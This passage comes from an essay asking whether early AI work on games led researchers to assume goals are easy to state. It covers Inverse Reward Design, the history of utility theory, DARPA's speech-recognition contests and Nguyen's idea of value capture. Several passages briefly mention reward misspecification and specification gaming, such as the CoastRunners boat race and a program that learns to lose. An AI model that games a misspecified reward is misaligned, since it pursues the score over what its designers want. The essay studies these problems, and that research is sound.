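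Koch and Peterson (2024) make a broader criticism in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, drawing on 45 interviews, archives and some 90,000 research papers. They argue that early researchers worked on "toy problems" such as the Tower of Hanoi and tacitly assumed that methods that solved these would also work on harder problems. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher, called this the "fallacy of the first step". The computer scientist Stuart Dreyfus, Hubert's brother, compared it to saying that the first primate to climb a tree had taken a step towards flying to the moon.

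When a method that worked on one problem failed on a harder one, the reason usually had nothing to do with goals. The number of possibilities grows exponentially from the Tower of Hanoi to checkers to chess, so a method that works on one can be hopeless on the next, even though all three have perfectly clear goals.

Russell contrasts the simulated Go board with the real world when he criticizes AI's reliance on fixed objectives. But he traces that reliance to much older sources and doesn't blame Go for it. So although Ensmenger documents the influence of games and Russell describes a mistaken assumption about goals, neither connects the two.

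### The evidence in its favour

Early researchers expected work on games to be useful elsewhere. Samuel wrote that his learning principles were "of course" applicable to many other situations. According to an essay from the Computer History Museum, the idea that games could seriously model parts of the real world was central to early computer science. Computers of the time could not handle the real world's complexity, and a game offered a "micro-world" with firm boundaries and simple rules. Someone who treats chess as a small model of business might well assume that business also has a clearly defined goal, as chess has checkmate.

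There is also continuity between the old games and the new ones. Plaat treats the programs that mastered checkers, chess, backgammon, Atari games and Go as a single story, and describes them all in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. He recalls that generations of game researchers, himself included, "were brought up with minimax". In 2006, a method that sampled moves at random and deliberately left some out worked much better at Go, which went against what they had learned.

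This shows that training on games can shape what researchers expect. It also suggests why a mistaken expectation about goals could outlast one about methods. A researcher who moved from chess to Go discovered that minimax was the wrong tool, but found a win condition that was just as exact. Someone who worked only on games would never have tested the expectation that goals are easy to state.

But few careers were like that. Plaat says most reinforcement learning textbooks are about a single agent finding a path or controlling a robot, and he presents his own book, with its two-player games, as an exception.

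The computer industry recruited game players. Ensmenger quotes a 1965 article on choosing computing staff: "Look for the chess player, the solver of mathematical puzzles". Several of IBM's earliest programmers played chess, and one had won the US Open. They may have brought habits from chess to their jobs, or they may have already liked exact problems and taken up both chess and programming for that reason.

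The most direct evidence about goals is how reinforcement learning researchers write down a problem, usually as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of the possible situations, the possible actions, the probability of each next situation, and a reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues point out in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that this description defines the best behaviour for a given reward but "provides no information about where this reward function comes from". A researcher can therefore invent a better learning method, prove theorems about it and publish the results without asking where the reward came from.

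Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues took the point from a 2010 paper by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, "Where Do Rewards Come From?" Barto co-wrote the field's standard textbook, and Singh later helped write "Reward is enough", so people at the centre of reinforcement learning had raised the question in print. But the designer in the 2010 paper already has a formula for what he or she really wants, and only needs to find the reward that makes a limited agent do well by that formula. The paper leaves open where the formula comes from.

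### A reward as a clue

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a designer who makes mistakes. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she doesn't think to penalize lava. If the robot later comes across lava and follows her reward literally, it may go straight through.

They propose that the robot should treat Alice's reward as evidence of what she wants, bearing in mind the places she was thinking of when she wrote it. They assume that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she would really like in those places:

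P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β w\* · φ̃)

Here w\* is the list of values Alice truly places on each kind of ground, and w̃ is the list she wrote down. The list φ̃ gives the average number of squares of each kind that a robot following w̃ crosses on her training map. The product w\* · φ̃ is the true worth of the robot's behaviour during training, and β represents how good Alice is at designing rewards.

The training map has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero, which cancels whatever value Alice truly places on lava. She would have been equally likely to write this reward whether she hated lava or didn't mind it. The robot can infer that her reward contains no information about lava, but not that lava is harmless.

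The robot then compares the worst that could happen on each route. Suppose a long route around the lava is worth 9, and a short route through it is worth 10 if lava is harmless and 0 if Alice hates it. The worst cases are 9 and 0, so the robot goes around. A robot that reads the reward literally takes the short route.

In simulations, the robots trained on maps of dirt and grass and then moved to maps that were 5% lava. Robots using this method entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. In a harder version, the robot had no category for lava, only a list of 50 sensor readings for each square. The method still worked well when the designer based the reward directly on those readings. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label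 some lava as target. Robots using the new method faced a harder calculation, because they had to work out Alice's values from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are not a weighted sum of the sensor readings.

A robot that plans for the worst will avoid an unfamiliar square even when it holds a pot of gold. The method also considers only rewards that are weighted sums of measured features, so it can't recover a goal that can't be written that way.

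*Inverse Reward Design* is good evidence that the usual mathematics takes the reward as given, but not that games are responsible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues never suggest this, and they use a game, the boat race in CoastRunners, to illustrate how a stated reward can go wrong.

### Objectives from outside AI

According to Russell, the study of making a series of decisions under uncertainty began in economics and operations research, the mathematics of running things like supply lines and factories. The Markov decision process came from that work, not from chess or checkers. Reinforcement learning later made it possible to tackle much larger problems of the same kind.

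Other fields also take their objectives as given. In slides for a conference talk, Russell (2017) writes that AI, economics, statistics, operations research and control theory all assume utility to be "exogenously specified", meaning that it comes from outside the theory.

*If We Succeed* traces the idea back to Aristotle, who wrote that people deliberate about means, not ends. In the seventeenth century, the theologian Antoine Arnauld added probability, proposing that people should choose the action with the best average outcome. In the eighteenth, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with *utility*, the value of an outcome to a particular person. Von Neumann and Morgenstern then showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximizing expected utility. In the 1940s and 1950s, some AI researchers wanted to define intelligence as imitating human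 thought, but the field settled on success in achieving objectives.

If Russell is right, AI would probably have ended up with fixed objectives even if nobody had ever programmed a computer to play chess. Later developments support him. A chess player knows exactly where every piece stands and what counts as winning. In the 1980s, AI researchers stopped assuming that knowledge was certain and began using probability to represent incomplete observations and unreliable information, but they kept the fixed objective. The resulting approach resembles statistics or operations research, in which the facts are uncertain and the objective is given, much more than it resembles chess. Russell notes that AI borrowed heavily from both fields, among others, at the time.

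The habit of defining goals crisply has some roots in games. Von Neumann founded game theory, and he and Morgenstern published their conditions for rational preferences in a book about games and economic behaviour. But they were interested in games largely as models of economic life, and the older ideas in Russell's history did not come from chess or checkers.

His account also leaves room for the influence of games. A theory can leave the objective unspecified without implying that it is easy to specify. Economists, for example, can let a utility function stand for whatever a person prefers without ever writing it out. In a game, the objective is already specified. A student who learns reinforcement learning on Pong and backgammon gets a lot of practice at maximizing a reward but none at deciding what the reward should be. Researchers could have got the idea of an unspecified objective from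 decision theory, but games made it easy to overlook that someone has to specify it.

### How speech recognition got its score

Speech recognition adopted a single score because its funders wanted results. According to Koch and Peterson, John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, ridiculed the field in a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, comparing its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into petrol. Apart from one programme in the early 1970s, American funding for computational work on language then largely stopped until 1986.

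In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at DARPA with a small budget, proposed a contest. Each team would build a program to transcribe recordings that were new to it, and the team whose program got the most words right would win the grant. All the teams had to share their methods. This became known as the *Common Task Framework*, or simply benchmarking.

Sears's colleague Charles Wayne organized the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon entered a program built on hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a statistical one that estimated the most probable words from recorded examples. The statistical program won narrowly. A year later five more teams joined, and the statistical approach won decisively. Linguists had dismissed such methods as "dumb engineering". Mark Liberman, a linguist who had worked at Bell Labs, recalled a colleague complaining that the contests were "like being in first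 grade again".

Researchers could score transcripts by word count without believing that it captured everything people want from a transcript. Koch and Peterson report that researchers acknowledged the measure was crude, since it ignored meaning, idiom and the importance of each word. If a doctor dictates "do not give the patient penicillin", a program that leaves out "not" gets five of the six words right, the same score as one that leaves out "the". The contests used the measure anyway because it could settle disputes that years of argument had not.

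The dates also count against the idea that AI's benchmarks descend from games. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* traces them to the late 1950s, describes them as dormant throughout the 1970s, and dates their revival to the late 1980s, when pattern recognition turned into machine learning. Annual computer chess tournaments became established in the 1970s. If they had taught the rest of the field to measure progress with scores, benchmarks should have flourished in that decade.

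During those years, much of AI had hardly any formal evaluation. Koch and Peterson quote a history of a DARPA programme whose grant-holders avoided embarrassing one another in front of the agency's manager. The manager judged their progress partly from "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness". In 1984 McCarthy used a presidential address to plead for more rigorous evaluation, which suggests that his colleagues had not learned it from chess.

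The contests did come to resemble sport. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) includes the Netflix Prize in its history of competitive benchmarking. Netflix offered a million dollars for better predictions of how customers would rate films, and a team won it in 2009, but the company never put the complete winning system into service. The familiar mismatch between a score and what the people who set it need arose here without a board game.

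Researchers in speech, translation and image recognition probably adopted crisply defined goals because funders wanted something they could measure, rather than because of games. Games influenced reinforcement learning more directly, since its researchers took many of their benchmarks from Atari and board games.

### Progress attracts researchers

AI might have filled up with checkable tasks even if nobody in the field had ever held a mistaken belief about goals, because researchers can show progress on such tasks and so win grants, jobs and students. Suppose a checkable area and a less checkable one start with 100 researchers each, and the first grows by 20% a year while the second grows by 5%. After twenty years they will have about 3,800 and 265 researchers, so more than nine in ten will be working on checkable problems without anyone having changed their mind about goals.

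Chess fits this explanation well, since Ensmenger credits its prominence in AI partly to the steady, measurable progress of chess programs. Koch and Peterson found that researchers crowd around particular methods in a similar way. In 2012 a neural network won ImageNet, a contest in recognizing the contents of photographs, by a wide margin. From 2013 the number of papers on neural networks rose sharply, while research on rival methods stagnated. Koch and Peterson add that once a paper's importance depends on a high score, the safest career move is to make a small improvement to the current winner.

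A weakness of the explanation is that whether a task has a score depends partly on what people choose to measure. Speech recognition became a checkable task because DARPA chose a measure and paid people to compete on it. Choosing a measure means deciding which parts of a messy activity to count, and people can do this carelessly.

Games could also have influenced what researchers believed. Students learn what a normal research problem looks like from the problems around them. If most of those come with a score, a newcomer may start to think of scores as normal, even if older researchers chose such problems for purely practical reasons. Games would be one of several sources of that impression.

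### What researchers said about goals

The researchers who worked on games first and longest mostly showed in their papers that they knew goals could be hard to state. If games had made people naive about goals, these researchers should have been the most affected. Shannon warned that the problems he hoped to reach through chess had solutions of varying quality. Samuel treated a definite goal as a requirement for a good test problem. McCarthy conceded that his definition of a problem excluded worthwhile ones, and Simon wrote that nearly all problems are ill structured until somebody formalizes them.

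The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop did express confidence, but about describing how thinking works, which is different from stating what someone wants. It conjectured that any feature of intelligence could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". That confidence can be explained without chess. The Computer History Museum's essay places the early researchers in a long tradition of philosophers and mathematicians, from Pascal to George Boole and Bertrand Russell, who hoped to make reasoning exact or mechanical.

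Of the early authors, Samuel came closest to being naive about stating goals, in his reply to Wiener, but he had already published an example of a program that learns to lose.

More recent researchers on games also learned that goals can be hard to state. Christiano and colleagues used Atari games to develop a way of learning goals that nobody can write down. Researchers at DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo, collected examples of specification gaming, many of them from games. Badly chosen rewards are easy to notice in games because everyone can see what the player was supposed to be doing.

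This is strong evidence that leading researchers didn't consciously believe goals were easy to state, but weaker evidence that they lacked a habit of working on problems with crisply defined goals. Researchers who wrote famous papers are not a fair sample of the field, and a caveat in an introduction may have little effect on how a researcher's students spend their time. Simon described a habit of this kind, the "standard posture" of starting from an idealized problem. People can work that way for decades and still say, when asked, that goals are hard to state.

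### How the habit could spread

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of games helps clarify what the causal claim needs. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), he argues that a game's designer creates a goal for the players to adopt as well as rules for them to follow. For an hour or two, the players care about taking a king or surrounding territory. The game gives them temporary relief from the many hard-to-compare values of ordinary life, because everyone knows exactly what matters and how well they are doing.

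Nguyen thinks this clarity is harmless, and often valuable, as long as players can put the goal aside afterwards. He worries about people who come to expect the same clarity elsewhere. He calls one form of this *value capture*, in which a person or institution begins with rich values, meets a simplified and usually numerical version of them, and starts to pursue that version instead. For example, someone may buy a step counter to become healthier and end up pursuing the count even when they should rest a sore knee.

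Most players put a game's goal aside when the game ends. The years AI researchers spent on games are therefore not enough to show that games taught them goals are easy to state. There must also be some reason why they would keep a game's way of thinking when they turned to other work.

Careers could give researchers good reason to keep caring about a score long after they last asked what it was for. A chess program's rating brings publicity and funding even after the tournament ends, and a record benchmark score can get a paper into a conference. According to Koch and Peterson, such scores gradually became a near-requirement at the leading machine-learning conferences.

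Value capture, as Nguyen describes it, would work the same way whether the score came from a chess tournament or from a count of correctly transcribed words. His examples include step counters and social media, which have scores but are not games in the sense that chess is. His account makes it plausible that researchers who pursue a clear score could come to expect clear goals, and he sees the danger in scores that have consequences outside play. Chess ratings were among the first such scores in AI, and DARPA's contests show that the field could acquire others without chess.
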